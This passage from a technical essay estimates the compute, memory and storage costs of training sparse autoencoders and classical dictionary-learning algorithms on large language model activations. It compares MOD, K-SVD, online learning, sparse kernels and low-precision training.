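If each token takes ten times as long, the product of atoms and tokens has to fall tenfold to compensate. If the number of tokens grows as m^0.65, where m is the number of atoms, a dictionary would have to perform as well with a quarter as many atoms. If tokens grow in proportion to atoms, it would need to do so with about a third as many. Sparse kernels put iterative methods at a further disadvantage, because they can reduce the compute an SAE needs by up to a factor of six, while FISTA still has to compare the residual with every atom in each iteration.

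Better codes look most valuable when measured by reconstruction error, because widening the dictionary reduces that error so slowly that a small improvement from better codes is equivalent to adding many atoms. Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder had 11% lower error than TopK. By the GPT-4 formula, a dictionary of 131,072 atoms with k = 32 would need more than four times as many atoms to match that improvement. But raising k lowers the error with less compute than adding atoms, and better codes cannot represent a rare concept separately if the dictionary has no atom for it.

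ConSDL gives a more direct measure of how many useful atoms a dictionary contains. On the vision model CLIP, about 9,000 of its 12,288 atoms recurred across runs, compared with 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. If only recurring atoms are useful, and their number grows in proportion to width, the SAE would need to be 2.25 times as wide to match ConSDL. That would take four to five times the compute, or about half of what ConSDL uses. Assuming proportional growth may favor SAEs, since most SAE types gained recurring atoms more slowly as they got wider, and some stopped gaining them. But this happened mainly in vision models.

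The largest reported reduction is in training tokens, and it comes from BeFOND, a method by Vafaii and colleagues. BeFOND has no encoder and instead estimates the probability that each atom is active, revising all the probabilities together over ten steps. It also enlarges the updates for rarely active atoms, which ordinary gradient descent trains slowly. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a BeFOND dictionary with 524,288 atoms, trained on about 6 million tokens, matched the Gemma Scope dictionary of the same width at classifying text with single atoms. DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope dictionary on 8 billion tokens, over a thousand times as many.

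Better inference does not explain most of that difference. Vafaii and colleagues also trained standard SAEs on 50 million tokens, and the best of them scored 0.774, the same as Gemma Scope. More data evidently stops improving scores on this test long before 8 billion tokens. Compared with that SAE, BeFOND reduced the number of tokens needed by at most a factor of about eight. BeFOND did score higher at 50 million tokens (0.789), and it was clearly better at changing one attribute of a concept without affecting others (0.827 compared with 0.748 for the best standard SAE).

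BeFOND might also allow smaller dictionaries. With 16,384 atoms it scored 0.771 on the classification test, almost as much as the best standard SAE with 32 times as many atoms. But the standard SAEs gained only about 0.006 over the same range of sizes, so width hardly mattered for them on this test. The test measures whether a dictionary has good atoms for 113 chosen tasks, not how many rare concepts it includes. On artificial data, where the true atoms are known, BeFOND recovered rare ones better than the SAEs did. Vafaii and colleagues name the extra computation as a limitation. By the formula, ten steps take about 40dm FLOPs per token, 20 times as many as an encoder pass, not counting updates to the dictionary. An eightfold saving in tokens might or might not offset the extra computation.

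Iterative inference has produced better atoms by some measures, but nobody has shown that it lowers the total cost of a dictionary. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a tenfold increase in cost would raise the million-atom suite from $170,000 to about $1.7 million, or 9% of the pretraining compute. A large laboratory could justify this expense if it valued atoms that recur from run to run. The cost of the 16-million-atom suite would rise from 36% to 360% of the pretraining compute, unless better codes also reduced the number of atoms or tokens needed.

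## Updating the dictionary, from full batches to one sample at a time

Once sparse coding has found a code for each signal, the dictionary update changes the atoms to fit those codes better. In an SAE, only one of the six matrix products per token computes the change to the dictionary, so an update that used less compute could save at most a sixth of the total. A better update could save more if the dictionary could be learned from less data, or in fewer passes over the same data. The classical algorithms made their largest gains this way.

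### Refitting every atom at once

The method of optimal directions (MOD) holds the codes X fixed and solves for the whole dictionary by least squares. The solution is

D = BA⁻¹, where A = XXᵀ and B = YXᵀ.

A is an m × m matrix with one entry for each pair of atoms. The entry is the product of the two atoms' weights, summed over all signals, so it is zero if no signal uses both. B is a d × m matrix with one column for each atom. The column is the sum of the signals that use the atom, each multiplied by the atom's weight in that signal. After solving for D, the algorithm rescales every atom to length one.

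In the earlier four-point example, the poor third atom (0.8, 0.6) had weights of 4.8 and 9.6 on the points (3, 4) and (6, 8). Its diagonal entry in A is 4.8² + 9.6² = 115.2, and its column in B is 4.8 × (3, 4) + 9.6 × (6, 8) = (72, 96). No point uses two atoms, so A is diagonal and the new atom is (72, 96) / 115.2 = (0.625, 0.833). Rescaling to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8), the correct direction.

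*K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) compares MOD with Olshausen and Field's update from the 1990s, which takes a small gradient step on the dictionary. Repeating that step indefinitely with the codes held fixed would lead to the solution that MOD finds in one calculation. An SAE's decoder also learns by gradient steps, as Olshausen and Field's dictionary does.

Solving for D takes about m³/3 FLOPs. Aharon and colleagues considered this nearly impractical for very large dictionaries, although their own largest had only 441 atoms. For 1 million atoms it takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, which is less than 0.1% of the compute for training one layer's dictionary in the million-atom suite for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. MOD uses more compute on coding, because it has to code the entire training set again before every solve. If each round of coding took only as much compute as one encoder pass, coding for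 80 rounds (the limit in Aharon and colleagues' synthetic tests) would take 160dm FLOPs per token, compared with 12dm for training an SAE.

### One atom at a time

K-SVD changes the atoms one after another, and adjusts each atom's weights at the same time. For each atom, it follows these steps:

1. Find the signals whose codes use the atom.
2. Compute the error that those signals would have without it, and put the errors side by side in a matrix E.
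3. Find the single direction that, with one weight per signal, best reconstructs E. This direction is the first singular vector of E.
4. Replace the atom with that direction and its old weights with the new ones, then go on to the next atom.

Signals that did not use the atom before the update do not use it afterwards, so the codes stay sparse. If each signal could use only one atom, with a weight of exactly one, the procedure would reduce to k-means, the standard clustering algorithm.

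Updating atoms one at a time matters because a signal can use several atoms. Suppose that only the point (3, 4) uses two particular atoms, which contribute (2, 0) and (0, 4) and leave an error of (1, 0). K-SVD changes the first contribution to (3, 0), which removes the error, so the second needs no change. If both atoms update at once, each corrects the whole error, and the contributions become (3, 0) and (1, 4). They add up to (4, 4), which leaves an error of (-1, 0), as large as before. When Aharon and colleagues tried updating all atoms in parallel, the algorithm still converged, but to a worse solution, and it typically needed more than four times as many rounds.

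K-SVD converges faster than MOD but yields similar results, according to *Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations* (2010). *Sparse and redundant signal representations for x-ray computed tomography* (2019) called K-SVD arguably the most widely used dictionary learning algorithm, but noted that both methods become very slow as the number and dimension of the signals grow.

Much of K-SVD's original cost came from computing singular vectors exactly. Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad (2008), in *Efficient Implementation of the K-SVD Algorithm using Batch Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, replaced that calculation with one round of a simple iteration. It multiplies E by the atom's current weights to get a new direction, rescales it to length one, and multiplies Eᵀ by the result to get new weights. It never has to store E. One pass over T signals then takes

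T(2dm + k²m + 7km + k³ + 4kd) + 5dm² FLOPs,

most of it for sparse coding. For a Gemma-2-2B dictionary with 16,384 atoms, 32 of them active, the part in brackets comes to 96 million FLOPs per token. An SAE training step takes 453 million without sparse kernels and perhaps 75 million with them, so a single pass of K-SVD is not expensive in arithmetic. But K-SVD needs many passes, and each atom has to wait for the previous one, which wastes most of a GPU's capacity for parallel work. It also has to keep all the signals available. A billion Gemma-2-2B activations take up 4.6 terabytes in 16-bit numbers.

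### Learning from a stream of signals

MOD and K-SVD both code the whole training set before they change any atom. Early in training, this wastes effort on accurate codes for a dictionary that is still poor. The online algorithm in *Online Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2009) instead changes the atoms after every signal or small batch. At step t it draws a signal y, finds its code z with an L1 penalty, and updates two running sums:

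A ← A + zzᵀ and B ← B + yzᵀ.

These are the two matrices that MOD computes from the full training set. The algorithm can discard the signal once it has added it to the sums. It then adjusts the dictionary to reduce

f̂(D) = (1/t) Σ (½‖yᵢ − Dzᵢ‖² + λ‖zᵢ‖₁),

where the sum runs over all the signals so far. This is called a surrogate function because it stands in for the true objective, which would require coding every old signal again with the current dictionary. New codes could only lower the objective, so the surrogate is never below the true value. When the squares are multiplied out, everything in the surrogate that depends on D can be written in terms of A and B.

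Minimizing the surrogate exactly would again require solving a large system, so the algorithm goes through the atoms one by one. For atom j, with aⱼ and bⱼ as the matching columns of A and B, it computes

u = dⱼ + (bⱼ − Daⱼ)/Aⱼⱼ, then dⱼ ← u / max(‖u‖, 1).

The second formula shortens the atom if its length is greater than one. For the four points, the two formulas give (0.625, 0.833) and then (0.6, 0.8), as MOD did, but they need only A and B, not the points. Mairal and colleagues found that one sweep through the atoms per step is enough, because the dictionary changes little between steps.

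Mairal and colleagues also proved that the method converges. The proof assumes that the data are bounded, that the surrogate always curves upwards by at least a fixed amount, and that every signal has a unique best code. Under these conditions, the gap between the surrogate and the true expected objective shrinks to zero with probability one, and so does the distance from the dictionary to the set of stationary points. The proof also relies on the convex L1 penalty, and they note that no such result exists for nonconvex alternatives. The proof therefore doesn't cover a fixed limit on the number of active atoms, as in a TopK SAE.

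### How much faster the online method was

Mairal and colleagues tested the algorithm on a million image patches, with another 250,000 held out to measure the objective. They used three settings, on a single 2.66 GHz processor core:

| Patches | Numbers per patch | Atoms | Active atoms, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, black and white | 64 | 256 | 10 |
| 12 × 12, color | 432 | 512 | 40 |
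| 16 × 16, black and white | 256 | 1,024 | 40 |

The batch version ran on the full million patches and on subsets of 10,000 and 100,000. The online version reached every level of the objective sooner than the batch version, whatever the size of the training set. Both used the same code for sparse coding, so the difference came from how often the dictionary changed. With batches of 512 patches, the online version updates the dictionary almost 2,000 times in one pass over the million patches, while the batch version updates it once. In the 2009 experiments, using small batches instead of single signals made the online method at least ten times faster.

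In a larger demonstration, they trained 256 atoms on about 7 million color patches from a 12-megapixel photograph, to remove text printed over it. Two passes took about eight minutes on an eight-core machine. Earlier work on the same task had used dictionaries trained in batch mode on 200,000 patches.

Mairal and colleagues also compared the method with stochastic gradient descent, which takes a gradient step on the dictionary after each batch without keeping A or B. In the longer version of their paper, gradient descent did about as well on all three data sets once they had carefully tuned its schedule of step sizes. Most of the speed therefore came from updating the atoms after each small batch, and keeping A and B mainly removed the need to tune the step sizes.

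### Why the algorithm does not carry over unchanged

With 256 atoms, A has 65,536 entries and needs a quarter of a megabyte in 32-bit numbers. With 1,048,576 atoms, the width of the smallest suite in the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it has 1.1 × 10¹² entries and needs 4.4 terabytes for one layer, enough to fill 55 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. All 61 layers would need 268 terabytes. Because A is symmetric, only half of it has to be stored, but that would still take 2.2 terabytes per layer.

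The next table compares the updates, leaving out the compute for sparse coding. Adam, the usual optimizer for training neural networks, keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient for each weight.

| Algorithm | When the atoms change | FLOPs to change them | Numbers stored besides the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | once per pass over the data | about m³/3 per pass | dT for the signals, m² + dm for A and B |
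| K-SVD (Rubinstein and colleagues) | once per pass, one atom after another | 4kT(d + m) + 4dm² per pass | dT for the signals, m² for coding |
| Online (Mairal and colleagues) | after every batch | 2dm² per batch | m² + dm |
| SAE with Adam | after every batch | 2dm per token | 5dm |

With a million atoms and batches of 4,096 tokens, the online sweep takes 512dm FLOPs per token, 43 times as much as an entire SAE training step. Updating less often would reduce this but lose part of the advantage over batch methods.

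Many entries of A may be zero, since a token with 32 active atoms adds to only 1,024 of them. Mairal and colleagues observed that large entries tend to lie on the diagonal unless groups of atoms are highly correlated. But 16 billion tokens would result in 1.6 × 10¹³ additions, an average of 15 per entry. For the sweep to take as little compute as an SAE training step, about 98% of A's entries would have to stay zero.

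Mairal and colleagues show that, in a simplified version of the problem, dividing the full matrix A by the number of signals gives the curvature of the objective, which determines how far each atom should move. Adam replaces this with a separate estimate for each weight. For a dictionary of this size, its running averages take about 120 gigabytes, 1/37 of the space A needs. A compromise would be to store only the diagonal of A, which is m numbers. Dividing each atom's update by its diagonal entry gives rarely used atoms larger steps, much as Vafaii and colleagues' BeFOND does.

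### SAE training is already online

Like the online algorithm, SAE training with Adam on small batches updates the atoms after each batch without coding earlier tokens again. With DeepMind's batches of 4,096 tokens, one pass over 8 billion tokens updates the dictionary about 2 million times.

The cost estimates already include this saving. The formula 12 × L × T × m × d counts each training token once, whereas a batch algorithm with 80 rounds would code each token 80 times. Moving from full batches to small ones was the largest gain in the history of the dictionary update, but it can't reduce these estimates any further.

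A better update might still let the dictionary learn more from each token. K-SVD is a natural candidate because it fits each atom and its weights exactly, whereas Adam only moves them a small step. Until recently, K-SVD could not run on enough language model activations to test this. Valentin and colleagues report that earlier fast versions had handled only hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples.

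### K-SVD on language model activations

Valentin and colleagues introduced their version, Double-Batch KSVD (DB-KSVD), in 2025 and revised the paper in April 2026. The algorithm batches both the data and the atoms. Each round of coding and updating uses a fresh batch of 65,536 activations. Within a round, 128 processor threads update 128 randomly chosen atoms at the same time, exchange their results, and then start on the next 128. This is a compromise between K-SVD's strict sequence and the fully parallel version, which had worked poorly. With thousands of atoms, two that update together seldom share many signals, and Valentin and colleagues found no significant loss in convergence speed.

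Two further changes reduce the arithmetic. Sparse coding uses matching pursuit with precomputed overlaps between atoms. To update an atom, the program multiplies the error matrix E by its transpose and finds only the leading eigenvector of the result, which is a d × d matrix however many signals use the atom.

They trained dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 atoms on 2.6 million activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, in 40 batches. With 4,096 atoms, 20 of them active, a full run took about eight minutes on a 128-thread cloud machine without a GPU. Extrapolating from a smaller problem, they estimated that the original K-SVD would need more than 30 days.

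This comparison shows how much DB-KSVD improves on K-SVD, not whether it is faster than an SAE. By the 12dm formula, one H100 at 40% of its peak speed could train an SAE of the same width on 1.7 billion tokens in eight minutes. DB-KSVD's running time also depends heavily on k, which hardly affects an SAE's training time. Raising k from 40 to 80 at 4,096 atoms increased the time per batch from 11 seconds to 338, because each atom then appeared in more signals and the error matrices became too wide to process quickly. With 16,384 atoms, the same change only doubled the time.

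DB-KSVD's reconstruction error levelled off after about 1.3 million activations at both widths, whereas Koriagin and colleagues' SAEs with about 16,000 atoms needed 20 to 40 million distinct activations from a different model. If wide dictionaries also needed that much less data, this would save more than any change to the arithmetic of the update. Valentin and colleagues present the figure as an observation, not a rigorous analysis, and they did not compare it with SAEs. Their run used 2.6 million activations, so a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would have only a 23% chance of appearing, and a run of this length could not reliably learn such rare concepts.

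DB-KSVD was evaluated on SAEBench, a public set of tests for dictionaries. At 4,096 atoms, it beat the older ReLU SAEs on nearly every measure except automatic interpretability, which tests how well a language model can describe the atoms. It was generally competitive with the newer types of SAE, again except on interpretability. The results at 16,384 atoms were similar, and DB-KSVD avoided absorption better than almost all the SAEs.

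Valentin and colleagues suspect that near-duplicate atoms caused the weak interpretability scores. The smaller dictionaries contained many pairs of atoms pointing in almost the same direction, especially at low k. A nested "Matryoshka" arrangement of the atoms reduced this overlap and raised the scores at 4,096 atoms. At 16,384 atoms, the ordinary version already had less overlap, and nesting did not significantly improve interpretability.

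The million-atom suite would be 64 times as wide as the largest dictionary in the DB-KSVD paper. At that width, DB-KSVD would have the same problem as the online algorithm, because its table of overlaps also has m² entries and would need another 4.4 terabytes per layer. Recomputing the table for every batch of 65,536 tokens would take 32dm FLOPs per token, nearly three times the compute for SAE training. Larger batches would lower this compute per token but need even more memory.

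### Whether SAEs get stuck in poor solutions

DB-KSVD and SAEs find their dictionaries in very different ways but score about the same. Valentin and colleagues conclude that SAEs find strong solutions, and suggest that both methods may be close to the theoretical limit on these tests. If so, a better optimizer would improve the scores very little.

Their experiments on images qualify this. They trained both kinds of dictionary on DINOv2, a family of vision models, and used matching pursuit to find the codes for both, so that only the dictionaries differed. On the smaller model, with 64 active atoms, DB-KSVD's dictionary explained 94.2% of the variance and the SAE's explained 86.6%. The SAE left more than twice as much variance unexplained, so it was clearly not at the limit for reconstruction. But its individual atoms were better at identifying image classes, with 92.4% accuracy compared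 with 86.1% for DB-KSVD's.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for further doubt by proving that SAE training has many spurious minima. At these points, changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the error as long as the same features keep activating the same atoms, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. If some encoder can divide the true features among the atoms so that at least one atom has to represent several of them, that division has a spurious minimum.

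Their smallest example has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two atoms, only one of which can be active at a time. The first atom responds equally to both features and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5), for a total squared error of 1. The second atom is dead. All the gradients are zero, so training stops, even though one atom per feature would give zero error.

K-SVD would usually escape from this point, because its atoms always have length one and it assigns each signal to the atom that fits it best. The shared atom has an inner product of 0.71 with both features, so a second atom at (0.6, 0.8) would fit the feature (0, 1) better, and the next update would give each feature its own atom. The second atom would fail to fit either feature better only if it were at exactly 45 degrees to both. In an SAE, the second atom's encoder row can be zero, so the atom is never used, however well it fits.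 Gao and colleagues make this less likely by starting each encoder row in the same direction as its atom.

The theorem shows that these minima exist, but not how often training ends at one. The analysis also uses an approximate loss that is accurate only when features are so rare that two seldom occur together, whereas real activations probably combine many features at once.

Tang and colleagues also measured how many known features SAEs recover, using artificial data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and dictionaries of 16,000 atoms. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with an encoder row was above 0.95. By this measure, TopK SAEs recovered 85% of the features and missed the rest, even though the data fit their assumptions and they had sixteen atoms per feature. ReLU SAEs recovered none, and their best matches had an average similarity of only 0.21. These figures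 may understate what the SAEs learned, because encoder rows, unlike atoms, also have to discount overlaps.

Tang and colleagues show that when there are more atoms than features, many different dictionaries can reach zero error, and some of them contain none of the true features. In one of their experiments with four features, the error was almost zero but the learned directions matched none of the four. Two algorithms with equal scores could therefore both have missed the true features. The agreement between DB-KSVD and SAEs is good evidence that switching to K-SVD would not improve benchmark scores much at these widths, but weaker evidence that either has found the features a model uses.

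Reviving dead atoms is an old, practical remedy that the theory supports. Aharon and colleagues replaced rarely used atoms with the signal that the dictionary represented worst, and found this very effective for avoiding poor local minima. Tang and colleagues tested a similar method on an SAE with 131,072 atoms for Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained on about 120 million tokens. Resampling dead atoms after 5,000 of the 30,000 steps led to a lower final loss than standard training, so the standard run had not reached the best solution it could. Valentin and colleagues compared dictionaries of only up to 16,384 atoms, and the problem is likely to be worse in much wider ones, since the share of dead atoms in the Claude dictionaries rose with width.

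## Sparse kernels, low precision and activation storage

The cost estimates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro include the savings from small-batch updates but not those from software engineering. Sparse kernels, which skip multiplications by zero, can reduce the arithmetic by up to a factor of six. Engineers have also fitted wider dictionaries into the same memory by storing numbers with fewer bits.

### Which of the six products can skip inactive atoms

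In a dictionary of 131,072 atoms with k = 32, only one in 4,096 entries of the code z is nonzero. Inactive atoms contribute nothing to the reconstruction and receive no gradient, so Gao and colleagues' sparse kernels can skip them in four of the six matrix products. In this table, B is the number of tokens in a batch.

| What the product computes | FLOPs per token in full | FLOPs per token with sparse kernels |
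|---|---|---|
| Scores of all atoms | 2dm | 2dm |
| Reconstruction | 2dm | 2dk |
| Change to the dictionary D | 2dm | 2dk |
| Change the code should have had | 2dm | 2dk |
| Change to the encoder E | 2dm | 2dk |
| Encoder's share of the change to the offset b | 2dm | 2dm/B |

The program must compute the first product in full, because the scores determine which atoms are active. The last product takes little compute because the whole batch shares one offset. The program can therefore add up the score gradients of all the tokens and multiply the sum by the encoder matrix once.

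With 131,072 atoms and k = 32, the total is within about 0.1% of 2dm, so the arithmetic falls by a factor of almost exactly six. Apart from rounding, the kernels produce the same dictionary as ordinary training. Iterative sparse coding and K-SVD change the dictionary, so researchers have to check whether the result is as good.

The saving is larger for cross-layer transcoders, in which each atom helps reconstruct the outputs of several layers. McDougall and colleagues note that the naive compute for such dictionaries grows with the square of the number of layers, and that a variant of these kernels makes it grow roughly linearly. In a 61-layer model, the average atom would write to 31 layers, which makes the three products that involve the decoder 31 times as large. This raises the maximum saving from 6 times to 96 times.

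### Why the time saved is smaller

GPUs are fast at dense matrix products because they can load a weight once and use it for thousands of tokens. A sparse kernel fetches different atoms for every token and does little arithmetic with each number. An H100 can perform almost 300 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. By that estimate, a sparse product is faster than a dense one only if fewer than about one atom in 300 is active.

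Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) measured a stricter limit in *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders. At 16,384 atoms per layer, sparse decoding was faster only with fewer than about 20 active atoms. The limit rose to about 50 at 32,768 atoms and 100 at 65,536, so a dictionary needs roughly 650 to 800 atoms for every active one for sparse decoding to be faster.

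This problem has limited sparse computation in language models themselves. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) made over 99% of the entries in a model's MLP layers zero and wrote kernels to skip them, but training became only about 22% faster. Wide dictionaries are much sparser than that. If all four sparse products ran at the speed Draye and colleagues measured for decoding, kernels would make a training step with k = 32 about 3.5 times faster at 131,072 atoms and 5.5 times faster at 1 million.

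Finding and listing the active atoms also takes time. *Speeding up JumpReLU SAE inference with custom Triton* describes a test with 65,536 atoms, 64 of them active, on a consumer GPU. The sparse product alone was 12.8 times as fast as the dense one, but only 1.9 to 7 times as fast when the timing included building the list. Tuning the kernels further seems to help little. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) reports a 5% gain over OpenAI's kernels from calculating the error inside the decoding step, with the same peak memory.

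Updating the weights also takes up a larger share of the time. Adam needs little arithmetic, but with 32-bit numbers it reads and writes about 28 bytes per weight. On an H100, with batches of 4,096 tokens, this would take about twice as long as an encoder pass running at full speed. With the batches of 131,072 tokens that Gao and colleagues used, it would take only about 6% as long as the encoder pass. Gao and colleagues found that batch size hardly affects the error a dictionary reaches at convergence, but substantially affects the error it reaches with a fixed amount of compute. Large batches may therefore lose part of their advantage when a team doesn't have enough compute to train to convergence.

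OpenAI's 16-million-atom dictionary was too large for one GPU, so Gao and colleagues split it into 512 parts of 32,768 atoms each. TopK selects the highest scores in the whole dictionary, so the GPUs have to exchange their best candidates for every token, and an SAE has so few layers that they have little other work to do while they wait. To limit this traffic, the researchers capped how many candidates each part could send. The scores also take up much of the memory, with one batch requiring 4.4 terabytes in 16-bit form for 16 million atoms. According to Gao and colleagues, a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scales.

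For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, sparse kernels would reduce the million-atom suite from $170,000 to about $31,000, and the 16-million-atom suite from $6.8 million to about $1.1 million, or 6% of the pretraining compute. With three sites per layer and five sparsity settings, the larger suite would still take about 90% of the pretraining compute. Almost all the remaining arithmetic is in the encoder pass. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that most earlier work on efficiency focused on the decoder.

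### Fewer bits per number

Sparse kernels do not reduce the number of weights. Training in 32-bit precision takes at least 16 bytes per weight, four each for the weight, its gradient and Adam's two running averages. A million-atom dictionary for one layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 15 billion weights and would need at least 240 gigabytes, which is more than three H100s can hold.

*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (2026), by Goodfire researcher chanind-goodfire, tested eleven ways of training SAEs with fewer bits, which differed in the precision of the weights, the matrix products and Adam's running averages. Each SAE had 32,768 atoms, about 100 of them active per token, and was trained on activations from one layer of Gemma-2-2B or Qwen2.5-3B for 500 million tokens.

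On a standard set of 113 classification tasks, 8-bit running averages made no detectable difference, while 4-bit averages lowered the scores on both models. A second, much more sensitive test measured reconstruction error on the first token of each text, where Gemma's activations are about 14 times as large as usual. These tokens were deliberately excluded from training. The table gives the results for Gemma.

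| Recipe | Error compared with 32-bit training |
|---|---|
| 8-bit matrix products, one scale per matrix | 0.98 |
| 16-bit weights, 32-bit running averages | 0.99 |
| 16-bit weights and running averages | 1.22 |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit integer averages with stochastic rounding | 2.1 |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit integer averages | 23 |
| 16-bit weights, 4-bit integer averages | 24 |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit floating-point averages | 66 |

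The first three rows come from single runs, and the others are averages of three. Weights and products evidently need few bits, but running averages need at least 16 unless the program uses stochastic rounding. A running average changes only slightly after each batch, and ordinary rounding can discard the same small change every time. Stochastic rounding goes up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. For example, 2.3 becomes 3 in 30% of cases and 2 otherwise. Stochastic rounding needs no extra memory and added about 1.6% to the time per step.

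Stochastic rounding did not help SAEs with JumpReLU thresholds, the type that DeepMind used for both Gemma Scope suites. With the same settings, SAEs had 17 active atoms per token in 32-bit training, 70 with 8-bit averages, and 86 with 8-bit averages and stochastic rounding. Rounding erased most of the small updates that should have raised the thresholds. Keeping 32-bit averages for the thresholds alone mostly fixed this, although chanind-goodfire tried it in only one shorter run. The fix takes almost no memory, since each atom has one threshold.

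Training had left out the large activations, so the sensitive test measures how well a dictionary handles unfamiliar inputs. It does not establish whether 8-bit averages harm atoms for rare concepts that appear in the training data. Those atoms receive few updates, so a training recipe that loses small changes could affect them more than atoms for common concepts.

### A million atoms on one GPU

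With 262,144 atoms, 16-bit weights and 8-bit averages used 45% as much memory as 32-bit training and made each step 1.4 times as fast. The cost estimates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro are already based on 16-bit arithmetic, so most of this speedup would not lower them further. In the Goodfire test at a million atoms, 8-bit products made each step about 5% slower, although an H100 can in principle compute them twice as fast as 16-bit products.

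chanind-goodfire saved more memory by calculating the scores in blocks of 65,536 atoms and recalculating them when needed, so that the program never has to store them all. At 524,288 atoms this halved the memory and made each step 39% slower. With both methods, a dictionary of 1,048,576 atoms trained on a single H100 that also held Gemma-2-2B. Recalculation with 32-bit numbers reached only half that width.

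The million-atom run lasted 200 steps, or about 800,000 tokens, which is less than one token per atom. It shows that training at this width fits on one GPU, but nobody has measured the quality of such a dictionary. At 0.78 seconds per step, training it on 16 billion tokens, as DeepMind did at this width, would take five weeks and cost about $2,300 in GPU rental. The GPU ran at about 15% of its peak speed by the 12dm formula, well below the 40% assumed in the earlier estimates. A team using this set-up would therefore pay more per FLOP but need fewer GPUs.

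With 16-bit weights and gradients and 8-bit averages, each weight takes six bytes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's activations are three times as wide as Gemma-2-2B's, so a million-atom dictionary for one of its layers would take 90 gigabytes and need two H100s. A 16-million-atom dictionary would need at least 18 H100s, and a billion-atom dictionary would need more than 1,100. These numbers exclude the memory for scores.

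### Storing activations or regenerating them

A team also has to decide whether to save activations or run the language model again for each new dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues saved theirs as 32-bit numbers. Eight billion tokens at one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B filled about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes), and all the layers and sites of both Gemma models filled about 17 pebibytes (19 petabytes). They calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Saving activations also let them retrain at a different sparsity level whenever they wanted. They would favor regeneration if disks were too small or too slow, or if they knew the right settings in advance.

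Disk read speed matters because training an SAE takes little computation per token relative to the amount of data read. Training one dictionary for Gemma 2 9B at full speed requires reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk. DeepMind therefore had several training jobs share a buffer, so that data read once could train dictionaries with different sparsity levels.

Saved activations also need shuffling, because those from the same text resemble one another and an SAE might learn patterns that depend on their order. According to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*, its researchers were shuffling 100 terabytes by the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*. In their first method, every job read the entire data set, which eventually took days. They switched to repeated passes that randomly split the data into smaller files, until each file fits in memory. Two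 passes can shuffle 10 terabytes and three can shuffle a petabyte. At DeepMind, Lieberum and colleagues shuffled only within groups of about a million activations, and they speculate that a perfect shuffle would not have improved the results much.

Compressing activations saves space but sometimes loses information. Draye and colleagues stored activations as 8-bit integers and compressed them further, which reduced the space they took up by a factor of up to 3.6 but introduced an error of 12.5%. The 3 billion activations that Goodfire recorded from Kimi K2 took up about 33 terabytes after compression, compared with 43 terabytes as plain 16-bit numbers. The library in *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* does not store activations at all, and neither did the Llama Scope project.

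For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one activation takes 14,336 bytes in 16-bit form, and the activations from all 61 layers take 0.87 megabytes per token. The next table is based on the assumptions that storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, which is close to a typical cloud price, and that the model runs at the speed Goodfire achieved on Kimi K2.

| | 1 million atoms per layer | 16 million atoms per layer | 1 billion atoms per layer |
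|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 16 billion | 40 billion | 600 billion |
| Activations from all 61 layers | 14 petabytes | 35 petabytes | 525 petabytes |
| Storing them for one month | $280,000 | $700,000 | $10.5 million |
| Running the model once | $11,000 | $27,000 | $410,000 |

With three sites per layer, the middle suite would need about 105 petabytes of storage, almost as much as the 110 petabytes that McDougall and colleagues stored for Gemma Scope 2. The largest suite would need several times more than any published project has stored.

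In this table, regenerating activations is far cheaper than storing them. DeepMind found the opposite, mostly because it compared storage with running the model again for every new SAE, while the table assumes that all 61 dictionaries train at once on a single run. If a team trained one layer at a time on 40 billion tokens, storing that layer's activations would cost about $11,500 a month, less than half the price of another full run. A large company's own disks may also cost much less than cloud storage.

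At Goodfire's speed of 14,000 tokens per second, training dictionaries for every layer at once would require a machine with eight GPUs to send out 12 gigabytes of activations per second, compared with 0.2 gigabytes for one layer. The team would also need to know which settings work beforehand, because a dictionary that turned out badly would require another run. A reasonable compromise would be to store activations from a few layers while choosing the settings, then train dictionaries for all layers without storing any activations.

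### The cost of running the language model

However little compute the dictionaries need, the language model still has to produce the activations. Running DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes 98 billion FLOPs per token, or 1.6 billion for each of the 61 dictionaries that share the run. An encoder pass also takes 1.6 billion FLOPs per token when the dictionary has about 112,000 atoms. With sparse kernels, running the model therefore takes more compute than training the dictionaries if each has fewer atoms than that. Without sparse kernels, the threshold is about 19,000 atoms.

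| Atoms per layer | Model's share of compute, full products | Model's share, sparse kernels | Most that a cheaper encoder could still save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 12% | 46% | 2.2 times |
| 1 million | 1.8% | 10% | 10 times |
| 16 million | 0.1% | 0.7% | 150 times |
| 1 billion | 0.002% | 0.01% | 9,600 times |

The last column shows how much further total compute could fall after sparse kernels if encoding took no compute. The possible reduction is small for narrow dictionaries and very large for wide ones.

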